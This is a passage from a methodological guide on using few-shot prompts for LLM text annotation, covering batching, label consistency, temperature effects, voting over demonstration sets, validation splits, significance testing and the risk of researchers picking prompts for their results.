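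Constrained decoding can also change answers that were already valid. For Llama 3.3 70B on the protest articles, it raised weighted F1 by 0.026 to 0.029 when the prompt included demonstrations and lowered it by 0.028 when the prompt included only the codebook. The same model's scores barely changed on the Pakistan reports. Across 48 comparisons between prompts, none of the significant differences reversed direction under constrained decoding, although six gained or lost significance. The method is reasonable for a long label set if the researcher first runs the prompt without constraints on a sample and checks the answers, because a high rate of invalid answers is a useful warning about the prompt that constrained decoding would hide.

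### Demonstrations that give reasons

A reason attached to a demonstration can serve two purposes. It can explain why the bridge letter counts as a request, as a note in the codebook would. It can also lead the model to write a reason of its own, which can affect the label only if the model writes it first. The template that Fang and colleagues recommend puts the reasoning after the score, which suits the first purpose.

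The German climate study explains why each of its eight examples does or does not show the framing in question, to give the model information. In *Evaluation of Clinical Trials Reporting Quality using Large Language Models*, Laï-king and Paroubek (2025) use explanations as a pattern for the model to follow. They asked models whether clinical trial abstracts met a list of reporting criteria, and one method gave the models one, three or five examples with an explanation before each answer. The best combination of model and method was right 85% of the time. Answering no to everything would have scored 70% on the larger of their two collections and 52% on the smaller.

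They see the explanations as useful information about how the model reached its answer, but one of their own test cases suggests caution. When asked whether an abstract mentioned who could take part in the trial, Mixtral 8x22B wrongly answered no with one and with three examples in the prompt. With five, it explained that the abstract did not state the criteria explicitly but that a reader could infer them, then answered yes, as the experts had. The label was correct even though the explanation mostly supported no.

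Whether written reasons improve labels probably depends on the model and the rest of the prompt, as the benefit of built-in reasoning did in Çelebi and Penczynski's tests. Li and colleagues found that asking for a justification, without any demonstrations, slightly reduced the divergence from the original human labels on the emotion task, by 0.02 to 0.06 across their five open-weight models. However, somebody has to write the reasons for the demonstrations, the answers become longer and more expensive, and a limit like Dwivedi and Soni's 20 tokens would cut off most answers before the label.

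### Many texts in one request

Most researchers send one text per request. Batching puts several texts into one prompt, so they share a single copy of the instruction and demonstrations. With 20 demonstrations, the 10,000 newspaper letters took 17.5 million input tokens when sent one at a time. In batches of 25, they take 400 prompts of 2,950 tokens each, or about 1.2 million tokens. Prompt caching reduced the cost only to that of 2.2 million full-price tokens.

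Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026), in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, tested whether labelling many tweets in one prompt makes the labels less accurate. Eight commercial models labelled 3,962 tweets about content moderation on up to four variables, such as relevance and topic. Each prompt gave two examples per category, asked for a JSON list of labels, and contained a batch of 1 to 1,000 tweets. Six of the eight models lost less than 2 points of accuracy when the batch size rose from 1 to 100.

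Larger batches often reduced accuracy. At 1,000 tweets per batch, Google's and Alibaba's models lost 3 to 4 points, while Claude Haiku 4.5 never lost more than 1.1 at any batch size. OpenAI's small reasoning models GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano lost 27 to 36 points at batches of 250 and above and gave many unreadable answers. GPT-5-nano began to lose accuracy at a batch size of five. Most models lost 5 to 9 points on the relevance variable at 1,000 tweets, but several became more accurate on the topic variable as batches grew.

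Gunes and colleagues found something similar with their bill titles. In more than half of their combinations of model and prompt, sending one title per request was not the most accurate option. Performance fell noticeably at 1,000 titles per request, especially for GPT-4o. Pipal and colleagues suggest that the other texts in a batch helped the model label topic, as they may have done with the survey answers on emotion. If so, a letter's label depends partly on the other letters in its batch, and anyone reproducing the labels needs the batches as well as the prompt.

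Researchers can also ask for several variables at once. Pipal and colleagues added up to 21 further questions, such as sentiment and sarcasm, to the four they scored, in batches of 25. With ten variables in total, every model except GPT-5-nano stayed within 2.2 points of its accuracy with one variable per prompt. With 25, seven models lost 1.6 to 6.1 points and GPT-5-nano lost 15.5. To test whether prompt length caused the loss, they padded a four-variable prompt with background text to the length of the 25-variable one. It did as well as the ordinary four-variable prompt, so the loss came from the number of simultaneous decisions.

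These results come from short English tweets on one subject, in a single shuffled order, and results may differ for long articles. Accuracy can also stay level while individual labels change, since new errors can replace old ones. If the model returns a list of bare labels and skips the seventh of 25 letters, every later label moves up one place. The list is then one label short, which shows that a label is missing but not which one. If the model also repeats a label elsewhere, the count will be correct despite the errors. Numbering the letters and asking for each number with its label uses a few extra tokens and makes such errors visible.

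## Whether demonstrations make labels more consistent

A model's accuracy can stay the same while its labels change. If a model labels 85 of 100 letters correctly on both Monday and Tuesday, up to 30 letters may have different labels on the two days, because the 15 errors may fall on different letters each day. This matters little to someone who wants only a rough share of requests, but a great deal to someone who will follow up individual letters or wants another researcher to be able to rebuild the dataset.

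### Where the variation comes from

Suppose the letter about the nurses' bus is labeled yes in one dataset and no in another under the same codebook. The difference could come from variation between runs, the wording of the instruction, the choice of demonstrations, their order, or the model. The choice and order of demonstrations can vary only in few-shot prompts.

| Source of variation | Present at zero-shot? | What demonstrations can do |
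|---|---|---|
| Repeated run of one prompt | Yes | Reduce it, by making one label clearly more likely |
| Wording or layout of the instruction | Yes | Reduce it, by supplying what a vague instruction leaves out |
| Choice of demonstrations | No | Introduce it |
| Order of demonstrations | No | Introduce it |
| Choice of model | Yes | Reduce it if the models infer the same rule from the examples, increase it if they don't |

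Demonstrations can reduce the variation that comes from uncertainty about the task. They show which words count as labels, so the model has less reason to answer "request" in one run and "yes" in the next. They also show where a category ends. When software draws each label at random from the model's probabilities, and p is the probability of yes, two runs give different labels with probability

$$P(\text{two runs differ}) = 2p(1-p)$$

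In the earlier Bayesian calculation, the model had seen no labelled complaints and gave the bus letter a 0.52 probability of yes, so two runs would disagree about half the time. Including one complaint labelled no in the demonstrations lowers the disagreement rate to 40%, and including two lowers it to 25%.

Suppose a second researcher reads the codebook more loosely and labels the same two complaints "yes". With those demonstrations, the model answers "yes" with a probability of 0.79, and two runs give different labels 33% of the time. Each researcher's demonstrations make the labels more consistent than the zero-shot prompt did, but a run with one researcher's demonstrations and a run with the other's give different labels 71% of the time.

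The variance of the label makes the exchange visible. Write y = 1 for yes and 0 for no, and let p_d be the probability of yes with demonstration set d. Then

$$\operatorname{Var}(y) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_d\left[\,p_d(1-p_d)\,\right]}_{\text{between runs}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_d(p_d)}_{\text{between demonstration sets}}$$

Without demonstrations, the variance is 0.25, all of it between runs. If a project is equally likely to use either researcher's set, the variance between runs falls to 0.15, but the variance between sets rises from zero to 0.10, so the total is still 0.25. If both researchers had labelled the complaints "no", the total would have fallen to 0.13. Demonstrations therefore make labels more reproducible overall only to the extent that the people who might choose them agree on the rule.

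The bus letter is an extreme case because it sits on the boundary. Over whole test sets, *Order Matters* found that accuracy had a standard deviation of about two points across demonstration sets, and about the same across orders. Individual labels may change more than that, since some changes cancel out in the score.

### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee identical labels

A model gives every possible next word a score, and a setting called temperature determines how the software turns scores into probabilities. With z_y for the score of label y and T for the temperature,

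$$p(y) = \frac{e^{z_y/T}}{\sum_{y'} e^{z_{y'}/T}}$$

At T = 1 these are the model's own probabilities. Lower temperatures exaggerate the differences between them, and at 0 the software always takes the highest-scoring word. When the prompt for the bus letter has no relevant demonstration, a temperature of 0.1 raises the probability of "yes" only from 0.52 to 0.69. When the prompt includes two complaints labelled "no", the same temperature makes "no" almost certain.

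At temperature 0 there is no random draw, so the same scores must produce the same label. But the scores can change slightly between runs. Computers round the result of every addition, so the order of the additions can affect the last digits. In double-precision arithmetic, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives 0.6. A provider's servers process many customers' requests together, and the number of requests in a group can change the order of the additions. For most texts this doesn't affect the label, but it can change the label when the scores for yes and no are almost tied.

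Two other things can change a label at temperature 0. If the model writes out its reasoning first, a single different word early on can change the reasoning that follows, and with it the label. A provider may also update a model or move it to different hardware without changing the model's name. Running an open-weight model on one's own machine, which Gunes and colleagues suggest as a possible remedy, gives more control over hardware and software.

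In one study, identical requests to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash could return different labels at temperature 0. How much the labels varied depended on the model and on how much the prompt contained. This result alone doesn't show whether demonstrations help, because a longer prompt adds both information and more text to process. Demonstrations should help when two labels are nearly tied, because a demonstration that widens the gap between them makes rounding less likely to change the result.

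Megahed and colleagues also ran their 14 models at temperature 0, with the same two worked examples in every prompt. The most consistent, Gemma 3 27B, gave 98.4% of the news articles the same label in all five runs. The least consistent were two versions of DeepSeek-R1, which writes long chains of reasoning before it answers. The version with 7 billion weights gave the same label every time to 86.0% of articles and the version with 1.5 billion to 76.2%, counting an invalid answer as a disagreement. Among the other providers' models, larger versions were no more consistent than smaller ones. Different models agreed with each other less than repeated runs of one model did, though chance-corrected agreement within groups of two to seven models was usually above 0.70. Because every prompt included both examples, the study can't isolate their effect on consistency.

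### Six runs under three kinds of prompt

Madhavan, Antonie and Scott (2025), in *FLARE*, compared prompts with and without demonstrations by having GPT-4 Turbo sort 900 texts from a collection of election misinformation into six types of manipulation: discrediting, emotion, polarisation, impersonation, conspiracy and trolling. The zero-shot prompt briefly defined each type, and the few-shot prompt added two labelled examples of each. A third prompt had fuller definitions, guiding questions and one worked example per type. The model labelled every text six times with each prompt at a temperature of 1.0.

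Madhavan and colleagues called a text inconclusive if none of the six answers had the required form, a category name followed by a colon and an explanation. They then read all the inconclusive cases and sorted them by cause.

| Cause | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Fuller definitions, questions and examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| No response in any run | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Answer in the wrong form or outside the label set | 0 | 337 | 0 |
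| Other causes, such as contradictory explanations | 0 | 126 | 31 |
| All inconclusive texts | 13 | 476 | 44 |
| Share of the 900 texts | 1.4% | 52.9% | 4.9% |

Madhavan and colleagues' results support a narrower claim than their conclusion that few-shot prompting can seriously damage reliability. Most of the few-shot failures were answers such as "Classification: Conspiracy", which put an extra word before the category. They counted these as failures even when the category was right, because the extra word would break a program that expects the category first. A more tolerant parser would have recovered the label, much as Dwivedi and Soni's second parser did. The third prompt included six examples and caused no errors of this kind, so something about the layout of the twelve few-shot examples is a more likely cause than the presence of examples.

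Some few-shot answers may even have been better than the zero-shot ones. For a text that praised Tennessee for "leading the country in innovation", the few-shot answers included "None" and a remark that the text contained no manipulation. These answers counted as failures because the label set had no such category. The zero-shot prompt had no failures of this kind, so it put the Tennessee text into one of the six categories at least once.

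The definition of an inconclusive text also doesn't fit all the published examples. In one, five of the six answers correctly named discrediting, yet the text still counted as inconclusive. Some of the 126 other cases may therefore come from how the researchers combined six answers into one.

The study counts failures but does not report how often the six valid labels matched. It is good evidence that demonstrations can disrupt the format of the output, at least in one model from 2023 or 2024 whose answers were not constrained. It doesn't show whether demonstrations make the choice of category more consistent.

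### Rewording the instruction

Barrie and colleagues standardized the comparison of runs and prompt wordings as prompt stability scoring and published software for it. The score is Krippendorff's alpha, with each run or wording treated as a coder.

A paraphrasing program rewrites the original instruction ten times at each of 25 settings, which produce mild to extreme paraphrases. The sentence that fixes the output format stays the same. The most extreme paraphrases are often garbled, which the researchers intended because they wanted to see how far the wording can change before the labels do. A prompt is robust if its labels change only when the instruction has become nonsense. If a mild paraphrase that keeps the meaning changes the labels, the prompt is fragile, and another researcher's version would probably give different results.

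Barrie and colleagues tested label consistency on six political datasets, each with two versions of the labelling task, mostly with GPT-3.5. Repeated runs of one prompt usually scored above 0.8. Rewording the prompt reduced consistency more, and for several tasks the score dropped quickly even under mild paraphrases. In the least stable task, the model had to guess how survey respondents had voted from a profile that left out their party and ideology. A newer model, GPT-4o mini, was more consistent on three of the four worst tasks but about as inconsistent as before on this one. Better definitions or more demonstrations would have helped little there, because the profiles did not contain enough information to decide.

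The researchers suggest investigating any prompt that scores below 0.8, a common threshold for alpha, but they do not treat it as a fixed pass mark. The first thing to check is the output format. On a task with numeric codes, GPT-3.5 sometimes answered "This text is about the environment" where the prompt called for "40", and the scores rose considerably after the researchers removed such answers. All their runs cost about 158 dollars, and 2% of the data was enough to show the main trends for most datasets.

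Liu calls the same property inter-prompt reliability. Liu tested twenty wordings of the prompt, ten formal and ten conversational. One of the best on the question-sorting task began "Examine the meaning of the question", and the worst began "If someone asks the following question". Both listed the same six categories. At temperature 0, GPT-4o mini gave the same label under two different wordings for about 71% of the 500 questions on average. Across the wordings, accuracy ranged from 0.39 to 0.76 for Llama 3.1 8B, a wider range than for GPT-4o mini.

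These prompts were single sentences with no definitions or demonstrations. A category such as "entity" is ambiguous, and each wording steered the model towards a different interpretation. Demonstrations should help most here, since two questions labelled "entity" would clarify the category more than either sentence did.

Çelebi and Penczynski's results suggest that examples make labels more consistent. Their smaller models' sensitivity to added text largely disappeared once the prompt contained examples, with some exceptions. They measured sensitivity by the change in accuracy, so some labels may have changed in ways that cancelled out. The full codebook had a similar effect on the smallest model's sensitivity to layout, so either examples or rules can apparently supply the missing information.

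### Agreement at different numbers of demonstrations

A direct test would involve labeling the same texts several times at each of several shot counts and measuring how often the labels agree. Megahed and colleagues used two examples throughout. Liu used none, nor did Nakamura and colleagues. Madhavan and colleagues varied the prompt but counted failures rather than agreement between runs. None of the four studies can therefore show how that agreement changes as the number of demonstrations rises from zero to five or twenty.

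The closest evidence is about how much accuracy varies. Wu and colleagues found that the order of demonstrations mattered less as they added more, while older GPT-3 models stayed sensitive to order even with larger sets. It is reasonable to expect diminishing returns for consistency, as for accuracy, because the first few relevant examples clarify most of what an instruction leaves open, but this is an untested guess.

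Most projects could run a modest version of the experiment. With 200 letters, four shot counts, five demonstration sets at each count and five runs of each set, it takes 20,000 prompts. Comparing the five runs of one set shows the variation between runs, and comparing the five sets shows the variation that the choice of examples adds. A study that used only one set at each shot count would measure the benefit of demonstrations but miss this added variation.

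### The same wrong label every time

Even perfect agreement would not show whether the labels are right. In the example below, the model has learned to count complaints as requests, although the human coders did not count them that way.

| Letter | Coders | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The council must bring back the Sunday bus. | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
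| My grandfather sold bread on this square for forty years. | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| The last train now leaves before the evening shift ends. | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Our street has had no bus since March. | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The labels are 100% consistent across repeated runs but 50% accurate. Demonstrations can cause this pattern as easily as they can correct it. If the prompt shows two complaints that a careless coder mislabelled as yes, the model's labels will become more consistent but less accurate.

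Liu describes a real case and calls it "stubborn consistency". The models graded 1,200 political claims on PolitiFact's six-step scale of truthfulness. Liu first scored each label by its closeness to PolitiFact's grade, so a near miss earned most of the credit. Across the twenty wordings, GPT-4o mini's average score stayed between 0.755 and 0.770, and Llama 3.1 8B's between 0.692 and 0.721. When only exact matches counted, accuracy was about 30%. Liu concludes that the models rely on what they remember about the claims, which keeps their labels stable across wordings but still wrong.

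The labels are clearly wrong but less clearly consistent. The sample held 200 claims of each of the six grades. If the grades are evenly spaced, a program that always answered with one of the two middle grades would earn a closeness of 0.70, about what Llama earned. A score that gives this much credit for near misses can hardly change with the wording. When Liu counted only identical labels as agreement, pairs of wordings agreed on just 46% to 71% of the claims. The amount of disagreement was nearly constant from one pair to the next, but only a high rate of agreement would show that the labels resist changes in wording.

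### Texts on which people disagree

Some of the inconsistency in labels may come from the text rather than the model. Nakamura and colleagues tested this with the 14 political science tasks that three doctoral students had also labelled. In the first test, seven open-weight models each labelled the same 100 texts from each study ten times at a temperature of 1.0. The table gives the share of texts whose label changed at least once in the ten runs.

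| Model | Texts on which the students agreed | Texts on which they disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 11.2% | 40.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.1% | 30.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1.0% | 6.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 11.9% | 15.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.1% | 3.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.9% | 2.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.0% | 1.9% |

GPT-OSS and Llama changed their labels between runs mostly on texts that people also disagreed about, and the larger Qwen model showed the same pattern on a much smaller scale. For the other four models, the difference between disputed and undisputed texts was small enough to be chance. The Gemma models' labels hardly varied on any text, even though three readers had disagreed about some of them. Nearly all of those disputed texts got the same label all ten times, so a model can label a text consistently even when the right label is open to dispute. Repeated runs of one model therefore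 help find hard texts with some models but work poorly with others.

Changing the prompt better detected the texts that people disagree on. Nakamura and colleagues built 64 versions of each prompt by including or leaving out six parts: a role, the definition, the classification rules, the label wording, a description of the study and a request to reason step by step. These changes add or remove information rather than just rewording the prompt. In the studies where the students agreed more, GPT-OSS gave different labels under two randomly chosen versions for about 4% of the texts on which the students were unanimous and 17% of the texts that split them. The difference was significant for six of the seven models. The exception was Mistral 7B, whose labels were the most sensitive to the prompt on the texts that people found easy.

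Different models also disagreed more often on texts on which the students disagreed. The researchers added six commercial models, for a total of 13, and calculated how often two of them would differ. In the studies with higher agreement, the rate was 7.5% for texts on which the students agreed and 25.0% for texts on which they didn't. In the other studies, the rates were 8.5% and 23.9%. The 165 online workers they recruited also disagreed more on the texts on which the students disagreed.

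One of the contested texts is a sentence from a party manifesto claiming that nobody needs a safety net "unless you've turned the health system into a highwire act". The coders had to decide whether it was moral rhetoric. It implies that someone has put families in danger but uses no moral vocabulary, and the codebook's one-sentence definition leaves unclear whether an implied accusation counts.

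Nakamura and colleagues take such cases as evidence that disagreement comes from ambiguity in the texts and rules. But a text might be hard and still have one correct label that a careful expert would find, and the models and students would then label it inconsistently because both are fallible. To separate the two explanations, the researchers rewrote the codebook for one task and had everyone label the same texts again. The task was to decide whether advice to American leaders during Cold War crises mainly concerned an adversary's politics or its military. Clearer definitions and explicit rules for mixed cases raised the students' alpha from about 0.27 to 0.64. Several recent models reached between 0.54 and 0.64 with the students, while Mistral 7B and the smaller Qwen did worse with the longer codebook.

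The students may have benefited from seeing the texts a second time, and one of them had written the new rules. The models kept no memory of the first round, so their improvement is better evidence that the original rules were unclear, though it comes from only one task. A demonstration can serve the same purpose as one of the new rules if the coders have settled what the label should be. If they haven't, the example pool will contain similar texts with different labels, and the model's answer will depend on which of them are in the prompt.

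### Voting over several demonstration sets

When labels depend on the choice of examples, a researcher can draw several sets from the example pool, say five, label every letter once with each set, and keep the most common label. An odd number of sets prevents ties when there are two categories. Ties can still happen with more categories, and Megahed and colleagues broke theirs at random.

For a single text, let p be the probability that the model gives the correct label with a randomly drawn set. With two categories and five sets drawn independently, the probability that the vote is correct is

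$$P(\text{vote correct}) = \sum_{j=3}^{5} \binom{5}{j}\, p^{j} (1-p)^{5-j}$$

| Kind of text | One set correct | Vote of five correct | Two single labels agree | Two votes agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.95 | 0.999 | 0.91 | 0.998 |
| Leaning the right way | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Evenly balanced | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Misread with most sets | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.98 |

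Voting across demonstration sets makes a text's usual label more consistent, whether that label is right or wrong. In the last row, the agreement between two votes rises to 98%, while the chance of a correct label falls from 10% to 1%. If a text is equally likely to be labeled correctly or incorrectly, voting doesn't change those odds, however many sets are added.

Shared bias appears in the last row. As with rewordings, all five sets go to the same model, and the labels on their examples usually come from the same coders. If the model treats every complaint as a request, or if the coders misapplied a rule throughout the pool, all five sets will lead to the same mistake. Using different models in the vote removes errors peculiar to one model, but models trained on much the same text can still make the same mistakes.

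The available measurements of voting, which cover votes over wordings and over models, fit this account. When Liu let groups of wordings vote on the question-sorting task, GPT-4o mini's agreement between groups rose from about 0.71 with single wordings to nearly 0.9 with groups of five and 0.95 with groups of ten. Most of the gain in consistency came from the first three votes, and accuracy rose by about 9% with ten. The agreement figures are probably somewhat inflated by overlap between groups. If Liu drew the groups at random from the same twenty wordings, two groups of ten would have shared five wordings on average.

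Nakamura and colleagues compared votes over models with votes over people. Using the models' majority label raised the average alpha with an individual student by 0.07, and using the students' majority label raised the models' alpha by 0.08. Voting therefore appears to remove about as much individual variation from one group as from the other. Nakamura and colleagues caution that higher agreement need not mean more accurate labels, because a vote can also overrule a defensible minority reading.

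Voting over demonstration sets should behave in the same way, but the sets have to vary. Retrieval returns the same nearest texts each time, so a researcher who uses it would have to split the nearest 40 letters among five prompts of eight, and the examples in each prompt would then resemble the query less closely than the nearest eight would. Fixed sets avoid this problem and make better use of prompt caching. Labeling the 10,000 newspaper letters with five sets of 20 demonstrations takes 87.5 million input tokens. With the caching discount used earlier, these cost as much as about 11 million tokens at full price.

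The benefit of voting over demonstration sets depends on how much the labels vary between sets. Megahed and colleagues make a similar point about models, remarking that voting may be unnecessary when the models already agree. Labelling a few hundred letters with each of the five sets will show whether voting is worth doing for the rest. The vote counts are also worth saving, because the final label doesn't record the margin. Human coders are far more likely to disagree about a letter labelled yes by three votes to two than about one labelled yes by five to nothing.

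## Choosing and validating a few-shot prompt for an annotation project

Suppose the newspaper project has 10,000 letters, a draft codebook and enough money for people to label 1,000 of them. The researcher has to decide whether to include demonstrations in the prompt, which ones to use, and then how far to trust the final count of requests. The researcher does most of the work needed to answer these questions before the model labels the full collection.

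### Two coders and a codebook

Nakamura and colleagues recommend that people first code a small random sample by hand to find weak points in the codebook early. Several models then label more letters, and people read the ones on which the models disagree. The letter about the nurses' bus would probably be among these, and the coders could then decide whether a complaint without a request counts. Nakamura and colleagues would drop any model that agrees with people much less than people agree with each other, since its disagreements may come from following instructions poorly rather than from a gap in the rules.

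Once the codebook stops changing, two coders separately label 1,000 randomly drawn letters. At 30 seconds a letter, this takes them about 17 hours combined. *Toward Responsible and Epistemically Grounded Multilingual LLMs for Computational Social Science* (Zaghouani, 2026) adopts Krippendorff's usual thresholds for agreement between coders, an alpha of at least 0.67 for tentative conclusions and 0.80 for confirmatory ones. If the coders fall well short, more work on the codebook will help more than work on the prompt. Otherwise, they discuss the letters they labeled differently, and the agreed labels become the gold labels. The two original sets of labels are worth keeping, because the model's agreement is judged against the coders' agreement before discussion.

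Dropping the disputed letters, as Çelebi and Penczynski did with their game messages, would be quicker but would make the score too high for the collection as a whole, because the 9,000 unlabelled letters contain disputed cases too.

Fang and colleagues advise researchers to decide in advance what level of agreement would make the labels good enough for their purpose. With a fixed target, they also know when to stop adjusting the prompt. If a third person labels about 100 of the letters, the researcher can run Omar and colleagues' replacement test, which needs at least three human labels per text. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where agreement among the human coders is at least 0.2.

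### Dividing the labelled letters

The researcher splits the 1,000 letters at random into three parts.

| Part | Letters | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Example pool | 200 | Supplies the demonstrations; the researcher can read the model's errors here while writing prompts |
| Development set | 400 | Compares a short list of finished prompts |
| Test set | 400 | Scores the chosen prompt once, and later corrects the estimates |

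Fang and colleagues suggest similar proportions: 10–20% of the labelled texts for exploring, 40–60% for selecting and 20–30% for the final evaluation. The test set is larger here because it is also used for a second purpose. All copies of the same letter should go in the same part. Letters that people labelled because models disagreed about them should go in the pool, since they are harder than average and would distort a score.

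The split matters because each revision fits the prompt a little more closely to the letters that led to it. In Fang and colleagues' example of scoring student goals, the first prompt reached an alpha of 0.22 on ten dialogues, and repeated diagnosis and revision raised it to 0.89. Much of such a gain may be real, but researchers can't measure how much on the texts that guided the revisions. The researcher should therefore stop editing the prompts before looking at any development score, and not use the test set until only one prompt remains. If the test score disappoints, the researcher should either report it or label a new test set after making further changes.

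Fang and colleagues also suggest balancing the categories in the gold-labelled set, which gives a more reliable score for rare categories. However, a balanced set has a different mix of categories from the collection, so its accuracy is not the accuracy to expect on the remaining letters. The researcher can correct for this by weighting each letter by the inverse of its probability of selection, if those probabilities were recorded.

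### Comparing a short list

Three prompts cover the main choices: the codebook alone, the codebook with a few fixed examples of each category, and the codebook with retrieved examples. For a short label set, the shot count can start at around five to ten examples per category, where accuracy usually levels off. All three prompts should have the same instruction, layout and output format, so that any difference comes from the examples.

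Testing one set of fixed examples is not enough. Suppose the codebook alone scores 81% on the development set, and five random sets of examples from the pool, each in its own order, score 82%, 83%, 85%, 87% and 88%. Examples improved the score by four points on average, but the gain from a single set ranged from one point to seven. The researcher can use the average to judge whether examples help on this task. The researcher may still adopt the set that scored 88%, but should expect it to do somewhat worse on new letters.

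A project that tests retrieved examples should also test a simple vote among the same neighbours' labels. The vote requires nothing extra, and on some tasks it came close to the language model's accuracy. Two hundred letters are enough to try it with two categories. With 49 categories, the same pool would average about four texts per category and might contain none for the rare ones, so a sensible minimum is several labelled texts in the rarest category.

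With a few hundred labels, a trained classifier becomes a serious alternative to prompting. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (2026) replaced the models used for classification in 24 published papers with decision models, which return a probability for each option. A prompt alone was enough on about a quarter of the test sets, mostly those that asked for a single judgment with plain labels. On the others, the problem was usually that the label's name left out an annotation convention. With 500 training labels, calibrating the probabilities and searching for better-worded questions closed most of the gap with the original models, about as much as fine-tuning a small encoder did. Fine-tuning an open language model on the same labels closed almost all of it.

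In *Text Classification in the LLM Era* (2025), fine-tuning a small model on a few examples beat zero-shot GPT-4 by more than 5% on two tasks, sorting Bible verses by topic and sorting requests by scenario. It did not help with sentiment. GPT-4 is an old model, so the lead may be smaller over newer ones. A project with 500 or more labels to spare for training, or one with many possible labels, should still train a classifier and score it on the same development set as the prompts.

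### How many texts a comparison needs

A score from a sample of texts has a margin of error. If the true accuracy is p and the sample holds n texts, the 95% margin is approximately

$$1.96 \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

| Texts | Margin at 85% accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100 | ±7.0 points |
| 200 | ±4.9 points |
| 400 | ±3.5 points |
| 1,000 | ±2.2 points |

Halving the margin takes four times as many texts. *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation* (2025), a guide for linguists, recommends a margin of one point for the final check, with an adjustment for the size of the collection. At the guide's example accuracy of 96%, a collection of 10,000 texts would need about 1,290 labels. At 85% accuracy, it would need about 3,290, a third of the collection. Few projects with harder tasks will therefore meet that standard.

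Scores for a single category are less certain because they are based on fewer texts. If 80 of the 400 test letters are requests and the model finds 75% of them, the margin of error on that recall is more than nine percentage points. Megahed and colleagues use a similar formula to plan how to measure consistency across repeated runs, where running each text more often reduces the number of texts needed.

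Margins of this kind are too pessimistic for comparing two prompts on the same letters. The two prompts get most letters right or wrong together, and those letters say nothing about which prompt is better. McNemar's test uses only the letters on which exactly one prompt is right. Take the codebook alone and the example set that scored 85%:

| | Right without examples | Wrong without examples | Total |
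|---|---|---|---|
| Right with examples | 310 | 30 | 340 |
| Wrong with examples | 14 | 46 | 60 |
| Total | 324 | 76 | 400 |

If the prompts were equally good, the 44 letters on which only one was right should split about evenly. With b and c for the two counts, the statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b - c)^2}{b + c} = \frac{(30 - 14)^2}{30 + 14} = 5.8$$

If the true split were even, a value this large would occur about 1.6% of the time (p ≈ 0.016). Treating the two scores as coming from separate samples of 400 letters would have given a p-value of 0.13 for the same four-point gain. The 95% interval for the gain runs from about 0.8 to 7.2 points, so examples probably help, but the benefit could be tiny.

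The researcher can use the same reasoning to decide how many letters to label. If one prompt is right and the other wrong on 11% of letters, as here, the researcher needs about 540 letters for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of four points, and about 2,150 for a gain of two. With 400 letters, the chance of detecting the four-point gain is about two in three. When results on a development set don't show which of two prompts is better, the cheaper or simpler one is a reasonable choice.

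Testing many candidate prompts also tends to inflate the best score, because the prompt that scores highest tends to be one that happened to suit the sample. Fang and colleagues call this the winner's curse. Suppose ten prompts are all exactly 85% accurate, and any two differ in correctness on 11% of the 400 development letters. The best of the ten will score about 1.8 points above its true accuracy by luck alone, or about 3.6 points above it if the development set has only 100 letters. Omar and colleagues found that models passed their replacement test in 35% of cases with the default prompting technique and in 47% when each model used its best of five. Some of that rise could be due to the same kind of luck. Running the chosen prompt once on the untouched test set removes this bias from the reported score.

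### Choosing a prompt for its result

The winner's curse exaggerates accuracy, but choosing a prompt for the answer it gives to the research question does more damage. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether women's letters contain more requests than men's. The first prompt shows no difference, so the researcher rewords it, swaps two examples, and stops when a version shows a significant difference. Each prompt mislabels different letters, and with enough prompts, one will make errors that fall unevenly between women and men. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of a false positive, twenty attempts would produce at least one 64% of the time.

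Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often such choices change a conclusion. They took 37 annotation tasks from published social science and had 18 models label the texts with five to seven prompts per task, producing 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses that a category is more common in one group of texts than in another, such as right-wing economic positions in Conservative and Labour manifestos. For each hypothesis, they ran the same regression on the human labels and on a model's labels, then compared the conclusions at the 5% significance level.

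Researchers could often get the result they wanted by trying different combinations of model and prompt. For 94.4% of hypotheses where the human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination produced one. Where the human labels did show a difference, at least one combination hid it in 98.1% of cases, and at least one reversed its direction in 68.3%. Even with only the seven best models, at least one combination produced a false difference for 69.7% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed none.

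Honest researchers who settle on one reasonable combination also risk wrong conclusions. Baumann and colleagues averaged the error rates for hypotheses with and without a difference in the human labels, and got 31% for GPT-4o and about 50% for the smallest models. GPT-4o found a difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show a difference, it missed it in 32% of cases and reversed it in 4%. Good accuracy gave only partial protection. One task had a weighted F1 of 0.96 and an error rate of 16%, while another had an F1 of 0.93 and an error rate of 50%.

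Whether a prompt contained examples accounted for only 0.1% of the explained variation in this analysis, and few-shot prompts were slightly safer. This is weak evidence against using examples, because only 21 of the 199 prompts had any. The analysis also adjusted for each prompt's F1, so any benefit examples brought by raising accuracy would be attributed to F1.

The headline rates need some caution because the models date from 2024 and 2025, and about half the hypotheses came from splits the researchers made up, such as texts with and without a keyword. A conclusion can also change when a p-value moves from 0.04 to 0.06, even though the underlying estimate has barely changed, and errors were most frequent near the significance threshold. Baumann and colleagues report that the rates stayed largely stable when they accounted for uncertainty in the human labels.

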